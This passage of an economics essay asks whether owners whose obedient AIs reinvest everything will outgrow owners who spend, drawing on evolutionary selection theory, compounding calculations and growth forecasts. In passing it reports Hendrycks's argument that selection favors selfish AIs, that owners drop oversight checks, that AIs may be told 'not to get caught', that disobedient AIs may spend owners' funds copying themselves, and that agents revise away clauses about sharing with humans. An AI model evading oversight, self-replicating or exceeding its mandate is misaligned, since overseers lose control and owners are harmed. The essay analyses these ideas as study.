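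Commenters on the talk objected that useful cooperation is not friendship. They argued that an AI that cooperates for advantage could drop an ally as readily as a person switches to a better appointment calendar. One commenter said that corporations have reputations and honor agreements, yet a world that contained only corporations would be dead. Another said that people have cooperated with others of similar power while treating other animals badly. Millidge conceded much of this, saying that competition can produce goodness but does not always, and that the resulting cooperation need not include humans.

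Human owners already have affection and a sense of fairness, so these would not have to evolve again. Compounding, however, steadily undermines Millidge's first condition. After fifty years the reinvestor in the example is ten times as rich as the spender, so he has less to fear from cheating her. Many smaller owners might still combine against him, since he could be richer than each of them but poorer than all of them together.

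### Whether such a world would be bad

Predicting that growth maximizers will win is different from judging whether that would be bad. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen, but he leaves open whether it would be good or bad. Hanson and Bostrom make similar predictions but judge them differently. Hanson expects our descendants to live near subsistence but be basically happy. Bostrom notes that if a plague killed every mammal, the germ would have proved fitter, but that would not make its victory good.

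Even a world run entirely by agents that want growth for its own sake might contain something of value. The agents would have to build spaceships and solve new problems to compete with capable rivals, so most of them would need to be highly intelligent. If any mind that can reflect on itself and its surroundings is conscious, this world would contain a great deal of consciousness. The agents' strategies might keep changing, as species do, producing variety instead of copies of one design. People who find nature both beautiful and cruel might feel the same way about such a world.

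The case against is that when strong competition rewards only power, things that merely accompany power in most cases, such as joy or beauty, can disappear as soon as a more efficient arrangement does without them. Cooperation would extend to useful partners but probably not to the weak, and there would still be wars. Nobody knows how closely consciousness is linked to intelligence, so the first hope may also fail. The defender of coupling quoted earlier guesses, without a calculation, that a future controlled by minds shaped this way would be about a tenth as good as one controlled by humans.

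When AIs serve their owners' values, selection alone does not lead to the worst of these outcomes. The reinvestor is a conscious human being who may have friends and enjoy music. His AIs might or might not be conscious, but the same is true of the spender's, because both buy whatever works best. The reinvestor's growing share does change how people use the proceeds. If he plans to build something worthwhile at the end, the loss is a delay. If he never stops reinvesting, his resources only produce more resources. Growth maximizers would also all buy whatever paid best, while human-centered owners might each have supported something different.

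## Whether selection acts on people, fortunes, firms or instructions

Predictions that competition will displace human-centered owners take their logic from evolutionary biology, which has a short test for whether that logic applies. The most cited version, from Lewontin's *The Units of Selection* (1970), has three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), different kinds must survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and offspring must resemble their parents in how much they contribute to later generations (heritability). While all three hold, the make-up of the population changes.

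Richard Lewontin, a geneticist, left the mechanism of inheritance open, so the resemblance can come from culture as well as from genes. He did not require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria have more broth than they can use, the strain that divides faster will still make up a growing share of the total. Likewise, the reinvestor's share of the pair's total wealth will grow even if neither the reinvestor nor the spender faces scarcity.

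*Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) sets out a stricter test, in which offspring must inherit the trait itself and the trait must help cause the difference in success. If the insiders who could buy shares in AI companies early also happened to be keen savers, saving would become more common only as a side effect of their access. For the two owners, the trait clearly helps cause the difference, because money that the spender gives to her hospital cannot also grow.

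### Candidates for the population

People vary in how much they save, and children pick up some of their parents' habits. But the reinvestor in the example has no more children than the spender and lives no longer. Selection on people would require growth-minded owners to raise more heirs who think as they do, which would take generations.

Fortunes fit the conditions better. They grow at different speeds under different instructions, and most of them keep the same instruction from one year to the next. Their growth can count as reproduction, even though a fortune that doubles is still one fortune. Godfrey-Smith discusses a population in which every individual splits into two, but one type does so faster. The faster type becomes more common even though every parent leaves the same number of offspring, and he counts this as a clear case of natural selection. Likewise, a fortune that grows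 by 10 percent a year doubles in about seven years, while one that grows by 5 percent takes about fourteen. Counting dollars instead of fortunes makes the match closer, because each reinvested dollar brings in new dollars that the AI manages under the same instruction.

Firms compete, fail and sometimes spin off new firms, but the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* that they pass on their traits too inaccurately to evolve. A firm's character depends heavily on its leaders, who cannot be copied into new firms. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage can spread through a population over 768 generations and still be there for another gene to build on. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, but Yudkowsky compares this to short-lived stars disappearing from the sky, which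 does not make later stars burn longer. *Evolution, Phenotypic Selection, and the Units of Selection* argues that a unit of selection need not be heritable. On that definition, firms would qualify even if they never evolved.

Complicated adaptations need many rounds of selection, so poor inheritance is a serious obstacle to them. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that one round can be enough if the winning type already exists. A self-copying machine that lost its off-switch would spread quickly without any new design. "Reinvest everything" is a short instruction that some owners already follow, so selection only has to make it more common.

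States also differ in growth, but there are few of them and they seldom produce new ones.

The remaining candidate is the instruction itself. Philosophers of biology distinguish replicators, such as genes, which pass on their structure through copies, from interactors, such as animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* credits the word "interactor" to David Hull, who used it for something that interacts with its environment as a whole in a way that makes some replicators leave more copies than others. In these terms, the instruction is the replicator and the fortune or firm that follows it is the interactor, so selection can act on both at once. Unlike an animal with its genes, the owner can rewrite the instruction at any time.

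### The Price equation

The Price equation, which bears the name of the population geneticist George Price, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + E_w(\Delta z)$$

Here $z$ is a fortune's reinvestment rate, $\bar z$ is the average rate, and $w$ is a fortune's growth factor divided by the average growth factor. The covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)$, is positive when fortunes with higher reinvestment rates grow faster. The other term, $E_w(\Delta z)$, is the average change in a fortune's rate, with more weight on fortunes that grew more.

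Take 100 equal fortunes that each earn 100 percent in a year, an unrealistic return that keeps the numbers easy to see. Ninety owners reinvest half of the return and ten reinvest all of it, so the average rate is 0.55. After a year the ninety have each grown by a factor of 1.5 and the ten by a factor of 2, and 100 units of wealth have become 155. Weighted by wealth, the average rate is now

$$\frac{90 \times 1.5 \times 0.5 + 10 \times 2 \times 1}{155} \approx 0.565.$$

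Nobody changed their habits, so $E_w(\Delta z)$ is zero and the whole rise of about 0.0145 comes from the covariance.

Suppose some of the ten lapse at the end of the year, perhaps because an heir takes over and starts to spend half. The ten hold 20 of the 155 units, and the rate on each unit that lapses falls by 0.5. If 22.5 percent of their wealth lapses, $E_w(\Delta z)$ is $-0.225 \times 0.5 \times 20/155$, or about $-0.0145$, which cancels the rise.

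Godfrey-Smith describes a similar case that the philosopher Robert Brandon devised, in which the trait is wealth. Richer people have more children, and their children are richer than other people's. But children also tend to be somewhat poorer than their parents, by just enough that each generation has the same mix of rich and poor as the last. All three of the usual conditions hold, but the distribution of wealth stays the same.

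Selection is much easier to stop when returns are more ordinary. If fortunes earn 10 percent, like those of the spender and the reinvestor, the reinvestors' share stops rising once about 4 percent of them lapse into spending each year. At that rate, the habit of reinvesting lasts about 24 years on average, or roughly a generation. If only 1 percent lapsed each year, and no spender ever converted, the reinvestors' share would climb from 10 percent and level off at about 78 percent. The outcome therefore depends on how long fortunes keep their habits as well as how fast they grow.

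### Outgrowing, copying and changing under pressure

Growth-minded owners can come to hold most of the wealth in three ways. They can outgrow everyone else, other owners can notice that they are winning and copy them, or competition can push owners to change their aims without imitating anyone. The covariance term captures only the first. Copying and changes of aim appear in the other term, this time as gains.

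These gains can easily equal those from selection. In the example with 100 fortunes, if three of the ninety spenders switched to full reinvestment at the end of the year, the average rate would rise as much as it did from a year of selection. With a 10 percent return, one spender in 210 would be enough. A rise in the average reinvestment rate is therefore weak evidence of selection, and laws that slowed the fastest-growing fortunes would do little if most of the change came from spenders switching.

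Copying can be slow, though. When one commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argued that firms copy each other's successful ideas, another replied that few American manufacturers had adopted statistical quality control, although its advocates had promoted it since the 1930s. A rich reinvestor can also copy the spender, building a hospital after seeing how much people admire the spender's.

Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research institute Epoch, described pressure of the last kind in a conversation with the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel. People who want political, philosophical or religious influence can end up in an arms race over what society believes, which gives them a reason to accumulate wealth even if they don't value it for itself. A spender who feared that the reinvestor would buy up the newspapers might stop funding her orchestra to outbid him. She would still want the orchestra,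 and might fund it again if the two agreed to a truce.

Written rules can drift under the same kind of pressure. In *Interactive Alignment*, AI agents revise their constitutions between rounds to become more productive, and clauses about sharing with humans can weaken or merge with growth objectives. The paper compares this to corporate charters, which often keep their public-spirited language after profit has become the deciding criterion.

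Whether copying counts as selection depends on the unit. Suppose an owner who spends half copies a rival who reinvests everything. If the population consists of fortunes, the owner has only changed behavior, but among instructions this is selection, because "reinvest everything" has gained a copy at the expense of "spend half." *Interactive Alignment* suggests that something similar happened in the 2026 attack by a swarm of AI agents on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Official accounts do not describe successful agents copying themselves, and are more consistent with successful agents winning others over to their ideas.

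### What obedient AI does to inheritance

Obedient AI makes instructions, and the skill to carry them out, much easier to pass on. An AI can follow "reinvest everything" for centuries, and a copy that manages a new subsidiary will follow the same instruction. *What fully automated firms will look like*, an essay on Patel's website, points out that a company could copy its best AI workers with their judgment and tacit knowledge intact, and predicts that selection among such firms will be faster than ever before. This answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, which depended on leaders being impossible to copy.

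Obedient AI also removes one reason fortunes have been lost, because an heir who has it needs no talent for business. Trammell said that some people have always wanted to accumulate wealth without limit, but they have not taken over the economy because their children squandered the money or their foundations spent it. Patel added that before index funds existed, heirs could not buy a slice of the whole economy, so a family that missed the few companies that did well fell behind.

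Obedience prevents errors in copying the founder's instruction to reinvest, but it doesn't stop an heir from changing that instruction. An obedient AI will start paying out half of the return as soon as its new owner tells it to. How long the habit of reinvesting lasts therefore depends on whose orders count after the founder dies. If the AI obeys the heirs, the habit lasts only as long as they like it. If the law lets the AI keep following the founder's written terms, the habit could last as long as the law does. Patel imagined an owner who cared more about accumulation than about his children and left everything to a trust committed to accumulation.

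Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago who took part in the same conversation, expected people who changed their minds to tend toward spending. He argued that people have mostly accumulated wealth to win admiration, and have then bought things or built libraries. He had no answer to the point that, with wealth so concentrated, a few exceptions might be enough.

The spender's instruction is also copied exactly. Her AI could keep paying half of the return to the hospital and the orchestra for two hundred years, even if her heirs would rather save it. Exact copying keeps the two types of owner distinct, which selection requires, but it can also stop differences from arising. Yudkowsky argued that if the designers of self-copying machines encrypt the instructions so that any error scrambles them, the copies will be nearly identical and selection will have almost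 no variation to act on. The same would happen if all owners left their AIs on the seller's default setting.

### Selection on AIs and selection on owners

The best-known argument of this kind is that selection acts on the AIs themselves. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AIs will vary because armies, companies and individuals want different things from them. Each generation will resemble the last, whether developers modify an earlier version, reuse its training data or let new AIs imitate old ones. And some AIs will spread more widely than others. Hendrycks expects selection to favor selfish AIs, meaning those that spread their own kind at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to.

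*the selfish machine*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this with the common reassurance that AIs did not evolve by natural selection, so they do not need a survival instinct and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. Perfect obedience would make the reassurance true, but much of Hendrycks's argument would still stand, because some of the variation he describes comes from the users. He imagines companies that tell their AIs not to break the law and less responsible companies that tell theirs not to get caught. An AI with the looser order has more options, so it will usually outperform the others, though both kinds are following their instructions. His definition of selfishness even covers many cases in which an AI takes over a person's job without intending to harm anyone.

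Obedience ends the competition inside each fortune. Lewontin describes cancer as selection among the cells of one body, in which the fastest-dividing cells crowd out the rest. He also describes a mutant particle in the mold *Aspergillus* that spreads within a fungus at the expense of the normal particles. A fungus with only mutant particles dies, so selection among whole fungi works against the mutant. Disobedient AIs could similarly ruin an owner by spending his money on more copies of themselves. If they obey him, his fortune grows or shrinks as a whole.

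If every AI obeyed, selection on values would therefore act on the owners instead of the AIs, while buyers would still choose AIs for skill and price. Selection already acted on owners long before AI existed, because they differed in how much they reinvested. Obedient AI would make that selection more effective because owners' instructions could last longer.

This holds only while keeping AIs obedient doesn't slow their owners' growth. In Hendrycks's scenario, people check an AI's work carefully at first, then drop the checks for efficiency after months or years without needing to correct it. Owners who dropped the checks would grow slightly faster as long as their AIs happened to behave. Selection among owners would then favor those who supervised least, and AIs with aims of their own could spread again.

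## Calculating how fast owners who spend lose ground

Apart from where two owners start, only the growth gap determines how fast one displaces the other. Suppose a spender and a reinvestor have fortunes $S_0$ and $R_0$ that grow continuously at the yearly rates $g_S$ and $g_R$. After $t$ years the ratio between them is

$$\frac{S(t)}{R(t)} = \frac{S_0\,e^{g_S t}}{R_0\,e^{g_R t}} = \frac{S_0}{R_0}\,e^{-\gamma t}, \qquad \gamma = g_R - g_S.$$

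The ratio between two fortunes growing at 2 and 3 percent a year therefore rises as fast as the ratio between two growing at 98 and 99 percent. If the owners start equal, the spender's share of their combined wealth is $1/(1+e^{\gamma t})$. Her share falls to 10 percent when the other owner is nine times as rich, which takes $\ln 9/\gamma$, or about $2.2/\gamma$, years. That is 220 years for a gap of one percentage point and 22 years for a gap of ten. The earlier example compounded returns once a year. With continuous compounding, the spender who spends half of a 10 percent return falls to a 10 percent share after 44 years instead of 47.

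If a reinvestor starts with 1 percent of all wealth, the ratio of his wealth to everyone else's must rise 99-fold before he owns half. That takes about 460 years if his wealth grows one percentage point a year faster than theirs, and about 46 years if it grows ten points faster.

### How the owner sets her budget

How far the spender falls behind depends on her rule for spending. In the cases below, she and the reinvestor start with equal wealth and earn the same return $r$, and he spends nothing.

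If she spends half of her return, her fortune grows at $r/2$ and his at $r$, so her share falls to 10 percent in about $4.4/r$ years. That is about 88 years at a 5 percent return, 15 years at 30 percent and 4.4 years at 100 percent. Her share falls faster at higher returns because her spending rises with them. At 100 percent, she spends half the value of her fortune every year, which is more than most hospitals or orchestras could use.

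If she spends 1 percent of her wealth a year, the gap is one percentage point at any return, and her share takes about 220 years to fall to 10 percent. American law has a similar rule for charitable foundations, which must generally spend at least 5 percent of their assets each year. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that this minimum would have almost no effect in a fully automated economy, because returns would probably be many times higher than 5 percent. The minimum would indeed hardly slow a foundation's growth, but if a foundation that paid out 5 percent started out as large as a trust that paid out nothing, its share of their combined wealth would still fall from half to a tenth in 44 years, just as it would today.

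She is much safer if she spends a fixed sum $c$ every year. Her fortune then changes at the rate $dS/dt = rS - c$, and its ratio to his is

$$\frac{S(t)}{R(t)} = 1 - \frac{c}{rS_0}\left(1 - e^{-rt}\right),$$

which settles at $1 - c/(rS_0)$. If the fixed sum equals 1 percent of her starting wealth, she ends up with 80 percent of the reinvestor's wealth at a 5 percent return, 97 percent at 30 percent and 99 percent at 100 percent. What she gives up is $c/r$, the size of a fund that would pay the bill forever, and a higher return makes that fund smaller. A low return is dangerous, though. At 1 percent, the bill takes her whole return, her fortune never grows, and her share shrinks toward zero.

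Few people want the same budget forever. If her budget rises by $h$ percent a year, $r - h$ replaces $r$ in the result. With a budget that starts at 1 percent of her wealth and rises by 3 percent a year, she ends up with half of the reinvestor's wealth at a 5 percent return and 96 percent of it at a 30 percent return. Her costs might also rise as fast as his fortune, for example if she rents a house on a beach that he and others like him keep bidding for. Her money then runs out after a hundred years, however high the return.

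### The cost of human safeguards

An owner might spend very little but insist that people check what her AI does. The salaries of a fixed number of inspectors are a fixed sum, which fast growth makes trivial, but a single delay sets her back further as growth speeds up. If she waits six months before using a new system, she loses about 2.5 percent of her position at a 5 percent return, but 39 percent at a 100 percent return.

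The most expensive safeguards lower the return itself. If checks cut it by a tenth, the gap is $r/10$, and the owner falls to a 10 percent share in about 440 years at a 5 percent return but in 22 years at 100 percent. One way this could happen, Trammell told Patel, is that a person who does the last tenth of a job can reduce the speed or quality of the AI's work on the other nine tenths. If the AIs work thousands of times faster than the person, an owner who requires human approval at every step might lose far more than a tenth of her return.

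The table shows how many years it takes an owner who starts with the same wealth as a reinvestor, but gives up some growth, to fall to 10 percent of their combined wealth.

| What the owner gives up | 5% return | 30% return | 100% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of her return | 88 years | 15 years | 4.4 years |
| 1% of her wealth a year | 220 years | 220 years | 220 years |
| A tenth of her return, through safeguards | 440 years | 73 years | 22 years |
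| A fixed sum, 1% of starting wealth a year | never; keeps 80% of rival's wealth | never; keeps 97% | never; keeps 99% |

### Why returns might stop falling

Returns of 30 or 100 percent can last only if extra machines stay useful as they multiply. The economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality keeps growing until a war or a reckless heir interrupts it, because the rich save more and earn more on their savings. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. A worker has two hands, so a third hammer adds little. While workers are scarce, each extra machine earns less than the one before, so accumulating capital lowers returns and raises wages.

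The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how readily firms swap workers for machines when machines become relatively cheaper. A common formula for output is

$$Y = \left[(BK)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (AL)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}},$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labor, and $B$ and $A$ are their productivities. If $\sigma$ is below 1, capital and labor are complements. Output then can't exceed $AL$ however many machines there are, and the yield on an extra machine falls toward zero. If $\sigma$ is above 1, they are substitutes. Output keeps rising with $K$, the yield on an extra machine never falls below $B$, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent.

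The evidence puts today's economy in the first group. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robustly that machines do not easily replace workers in the United States as a whole. Capital's share of income in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent, which would be unlikely if machines could produce without people.

Full automation would end this. Trammell and Patel use the term to mean that capital is abundant and machines can produce everything people want, or a close substitute for it. Robots could then build and run the next robot factory, so the return on capital would stop falling as capital grew. The people who save most would pull further and further ahead. If everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return, inequality would instead level off, though at a very high level. Trammell and Patel also expect small investors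 to earn less than large ones, because some of the fastest-growing firms sell shares only to large investors. Private firms held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold about 19 percent now. A reinvestor whose return was two percentage points higher than the spender's would gain on her exactly as fast as if she had spent another 2 percent of her wealth each year.

Falling returns have protected workers better than they have protected owners who spend. Wages rose while capital accumulated, which kept income from concentrating. When returns fall, an owner who spends half her return loses share more slowly, but one who spends a fixed percentage of her wealth loses just as much as before, and one with a fixed budget loses more.

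### Depreciation and obsolescence

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI may make it easier to substitute capital for labor, but he doubts that capital would then grow forever. Savers want a return of perhaps 3 to 5 percent a year for waiting, and they also need to replace machines that wear out or become obsolete. If physical wear takes 5 percent of a machine's value each year and newer models take another 20 to 30 percent, he argues, an investment might have to yield about 33 percent a year before anyone would add to the stock of capital. For capital to grow forever, the yield would have to stay that high no matter how much capital had accumulated. If it ever fell below that level, accumulation would stop, and capital's share of income might settle at 70 or 80 percent. Fast progress also tends to bring both easy substitution and rapid obsolescence.

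AI becomes obsolete quickly. In *Economic impact of AI*, Epoch AI reports that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. The chips themselves need not lose value that fast, since better software can also lower the cost. Patel noted in mid-2026 that an H100, an Nvidia AI chip, cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, because smarter models had made computing time more valuable.

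Albrecht's argument is about capital's share of income, not who will own the capital. The returns in the table are net of depreciation, so the hurdle affects how high they can be but not how they compound. When accumulation stops in his model, capital still earns its owners 3 to 5 percent a year net, and the typical owner spends all of it. The wealth of an owner who reinvested his return would grow 3 to 5 percentage points a year faster than the typical owner's, at least until he owned so much that he pushed the return down. Someone who spent half her return would fall to a 10 percent share in roughly 90 to 150 years. Albrecht has good reasons to doubt that labor income will vanish, but continued labor income would only slow this shift in ownership.

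### Wanting fewer robots

Imas, the economist who spoke with Patel and Trammell, described another way returns could fall, though he did not predict that they would. If people had enough of what machines make, investment would pay less, so the rich would have less reason to invest and would consume more. They would spend more on what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services that people value partly because a human is involved, such as a doctor delivering a diagnosis in person. He described an experiment in which people bid real money for an art print. They offered much more for a print made by a person than for one made by an AI. Offers for the human print fell sharply when it was one of 500 copies, but copies made no difference to the price of the AI print. This suggests that buyers wanted a connection with the artist, though Imas said that much more research was needed.

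Trammell replied that new products can sustain demand for machine-made goods. A Mongolian economist of the distant past might have predicted that rich people would soon have enough horses, yogurt and yurts, and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Nobody has good data on how quickly people tire of machine-made goods, so the disagreement is hard to settle. But selection works against Imas's mechanism. Trammell pointed out that a person who always wants more capital will save more than one who has enough, and will eventually hold most of the wealth. The preferences of the satisfied majority would then have less and less effect on the return on capital.

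Falling prices are a more serious problem for an owner who hopes that fast growth will protect her. Trammell imagined one robot turning into a hundred in a year, a return of about 10,000 percent when counted in robots. If the price of a robot, measured in concert tickets, fell to one ninety-fifth of its old level over the same year, the hundred robots would buy only about 5 percent more concerts than the first robot could have. The spender pays for an orchestra, so the 5 percent return is the one that matters to her. Buying a fixed number of concerts, costing 1 percent of her starting wealth each year, would leave her with 80 percent of the reinvestor's fortune, just as it would in a slow economy. Her hospital could be different, because if machines did most of the work there, it would become cheaper along with the robots, and the bill would soon be too small to matter.

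### If the law or the owners change

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts Trammell and Patel's calculation ("This is basic math") but rejects the scenario to which they apply it. Their conclusion requires that humans own most of the capital, control it sensibly while machines outthink them, and keep their legal claims however large those claims become. He thinks it unlikely that all these conditions would last. The best returns, he writes, would go to AIs that someone has directly or indirectly instructed to seek them, so if the law let AIs own property, they would end up with all the capital.

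Obedient AI can make up for an owner's poor judgment, but it doesn't ensure that courts or governments will respect ownership of half the world's factories. The trust Patel imagined, which is committed to accumulating wealth, would reinvest without even having a household to support.

### Estimates of explosive growth

Growth forecasts matter here because very fast growth needs high returns. If wealth grows only through reinvestment, it can't grow faster than the return on it, so an economy growing by 30 percent a year would need an average return of at least 30 percent. Suppose two owners start with equal wealth and earn that return, and one reinvests everything while the other spends half of the return. The one who spends would hold only 10 percent of their combined wealth within 15 years.

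Economists disagree about whether this could happen. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 percent to American output over ten years, with forecasters who think world output could grow by more than 30 percent a year. They argue for moderate optimism based on *GATE* (2025), an Epoch model that combines the computing power behind AI development, the automation of tasks, and investment. In Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE*, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3 percent, or very roughly 6 to 60 percent a year. The model assumes that every task becomes automatable once enough computing power and innovation have accumulated.

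Removing that assumption changes the result completely. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) treat production as a chain of tasks that are all essential, with an elasticity of substitution between them of 0.3. Suppose machines became infinitely good at tasks that account for a fraction $s$ of output. Output would then rise by a factor of only

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-s}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{1-\sigma}}.$$

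Perfectly automating software, which is about 2 percent of the American economy, would raise output by less than 1 percent, and perfectly automating a third of the economy would raise it by less than 20 percent. The tasks that people still do slowly, which Jones and Tonetti call weak links, limit the gains.

Jones and Tonetti's simulations then let automation spread and help produce new ideas, which speeds up further automation. If machines keep improving at the pace of the whole business sector since 1950, growth reaches only about 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the entire economy behaves like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060, but only because the last weak links disappear. If a few percent of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. Capital's share of income then shrinks toward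 zero, and the reinvestor and the spender would both lose ground to workers.

Charles Jones concludes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, so the large gains come late. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) makes the same point for a general audience.

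Critics of the weak-links view mostly dispute the pace. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that Jones's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent by 2040, while the blogger expects at least 30 percent because he thinks automation will come sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. The theoretical paper *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) shows that an economy can come to run on capital alone even when tasks are complementary. In its model, machines improve by learning from the data they generate as they work. Automation can then spread to new tasks faster than spending shifts toward the tasks where productivity lags (the Baumol effect). This fits Jones and Tonetti's results, in which the outcome depends on whether some tasks can never be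 automated.

Other bottlenecks are physical. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists shortages of human labor, computing power and data that could weaken the loop in which AI speeds up AI research. *Equipment, Structures, and the Limits of Investment-Specific Technological Change* (Lee, 2026) finds that in rich countries equipment has become cheaper while buildings have become more expensive, partly because construction has grown less productive, and that this slows growth. Fortune's *AI doesn't end scarcity, it relocates it* (2026) names grid connections, gas turbines, transformers and gallium as current constraints, notes that China refines almost all gallium, and says that profits go to whoever owns the scarce input. Trammell and Patel report that natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income today, but expect that share to approach 100 percent if solar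 panels and robot factories eventually fill the planet. A reinvestor who owned only robots would then lose ground to someone who owned land.

Bottlenecks limit explosive growth more than they limit selection. In Jones and Tonetti's cautious scenario, capital keeps earning about 36 percent of income. If capital stays worth about two and a half years of output, as at the start of their simulation, and depreciates 5 percent a year, its net return is roughly 9 percent a year. At that rate, an owner who spent half her return would still fall to a 10 percent share in about 47 years. Taxes and lower market returns would slow her decline, but nothing in the scenario would reverse it.

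Ownership can shift a long way even without fast growth or any difference in thrift. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that pays license fees to a foreign owner of AI. The fees stay at about an eighth of the country's output, yet the foreign share of its capital rises to about 70 percent. If the fees grow as automation spreads, the foreign share approaches 100 percent. Wossnig presents these figures as consequences of his assumptions, not as forecasts. The foreign owner gains because of the fees, so he could spend part of them on hospitals and orchestras at home and still increase his share. Similarly, a human-centered owner whose annual return was three percentage points higher than the reinvestor's could spend 2 percent of her wealth every year and still gain on him.

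## Theorems on which investors survive in markets

The calculations above took an owner's spending rule as given. Some economists instead start with how patient people are and what they expect, and work out who still has a share of total wealth in the very long run if these people trade with each other. They developed this approach to learn whether markets weed out bad decisions, and did not have AI in mind.

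The idea that markets select for certain behavior began as a defense of the assumption that firms maximize profits. Critics objected that managers lack the information and tools to do so. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 replied that managers don't need to calculate how to maximize profits. They argued that a firm that happens to act like a profit maximizer will prosper and expand, while other firms lose resources and can continue only with outside money. Alchian added that a firm's survival depends on its profits relative to its rivals'.

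*Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, a survey by Blume and Easley (2008), describes Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner's study of firms that maximize the expected value of their dividends. Such a firm will almost certainly fail at some point, while firms that follow other rules have a chance of lasting forever. Cash that a firm has paid out can't cover later losses. The firms that last can attract new investors, so after a long time practically all the survivors would be firms that had not maximized profits for their owners.

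In the 1960s, economists applied the same reasoning to stock market investors. As Beker (2023) describes the claim in *The Market Selection Hypothesis*, trading moves wealth between investors, and those whose beliefs are closest to the truth eventually dominate the market. Prices then settle where they would be if only those investors traded. Writers often credit Friedman with this version, but Blume and Easley consider that a mistake and credit Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner with working out what the idea meant for asset markets.

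### The most patient household

Patience matters in these theorems as much as good judgment does. Economists measure impatience by a discount rate. A person with a yearly rate of 2 percent values a pleasure a year from now about 2 percent less than the same pleasure today. The Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that if families had different discount rates, the thrifty would end up with everything they could want and the rest would live at subsistence.

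The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. His households can save but can't borrow against their future wages. As capital accumulates, its return falls until it equals the discount rate of the most patient household. At that return, the most patient household keeps its wealth. Every other household is less patient, so it spends its wealth until it has only its wages. In a fully automated economy, where wages might be tiny, those households would have very little.

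The process is slow if households differ only slightly. Suppose two people with discount rates of 1 and 2 percent start with equal consumption and can lend and borrow freely. Both have logarithmic utility, meaning that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction. Whatever the return, the patient person's consumption grows one percentage point a year faster, and it takes about 230 years to become 10 times the other's.

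### Why only patience and accuracy count

In 2000 Alvaro Sandroni proved that, among equally patient investors, if any have accurate beliefs, only those investors survive. In *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), Blume and Easley extended the result to a much larger class of economies. In their model, a fixed number of traders live forever. At each date, one of several possible states of the world, such as a good or a bad harvest, occurs at random. Markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy a claim that pays off in any state they choose. Total output varies but never rises above a fixed ceiling.

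Trader $i$ discounts the future by a factor $\beta_i$ per period, which is close to 1 for a patient person. She gives a history of states up to date $t$ the probability $p_i$, and she gets utility $u_i(c)$ from consuming $c$. With complete markets, no trade that would benefit everyone remains undone. The outcome must therefore maximize a weighted sum of everybody's expected utility, in which trader $i$ has some weight $\lambda_i$. At the maximum,

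$$\lambda_i\,\beta_i^t\,p_i\,u_i'(c_{i,t}) = \eta_t$$

for every trader. The derivative $u_i'$ is the value to her of a little more consumption, and $\eta_t$ is the same for everyone. If the left side were larger for one trader than for another, moving some consumption to her would raise the sum.

Dividing trader $i$'s condition by trader 1's gives

$$\frac{u_i'(c_{i,t})}{u_1'(c_{1,t})} = \frac{\lambda_1}{\lambda_i}\left(\frac{\beta_1}{\beta_i}\right)^t\frac{p_1}{p_i}.$$

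Suppose now that the states are like independent throws of the same die. Take the logarithm of both sides and divide by $t$. The weights don't change over time, so their contribution shrinks to nothing. By the law of large numbers, the beliefs contribute a fixed average per period. What remains is the difference $s_1 - s_i$ between two survival indices, where

$$s_i = \log\beta_i - I_i, \qquad I_i = \sum_s \pi_s \log\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_{i,s}}.$$

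Here $\pi_s$ is the true probability of state $s$ and $\pi_{i,s}$ is the probability that trader $i$ assigns to it. The error $I_i$ is zero if her beliefs are right and grows as they become less accurate.

If trader 1's index is higher, the ratio of the two derivatives grows without limit. Trader 1 can never consume more than the economy produces, so her derivative can't fall to zero. Trader 2's must therefore rise to infinity, which happens only if his consumption shrinks toward zero. The index doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function, so a cautious investor and a bold one with the same patience and beliefs have the same index. It also doesn't depend on the weights, which reflect each trader's starting wealth, so a patient trader who starts with a thousandth of the wealth will eventually overtake an impatient one with the same beliefs who starts with nearly all of it.

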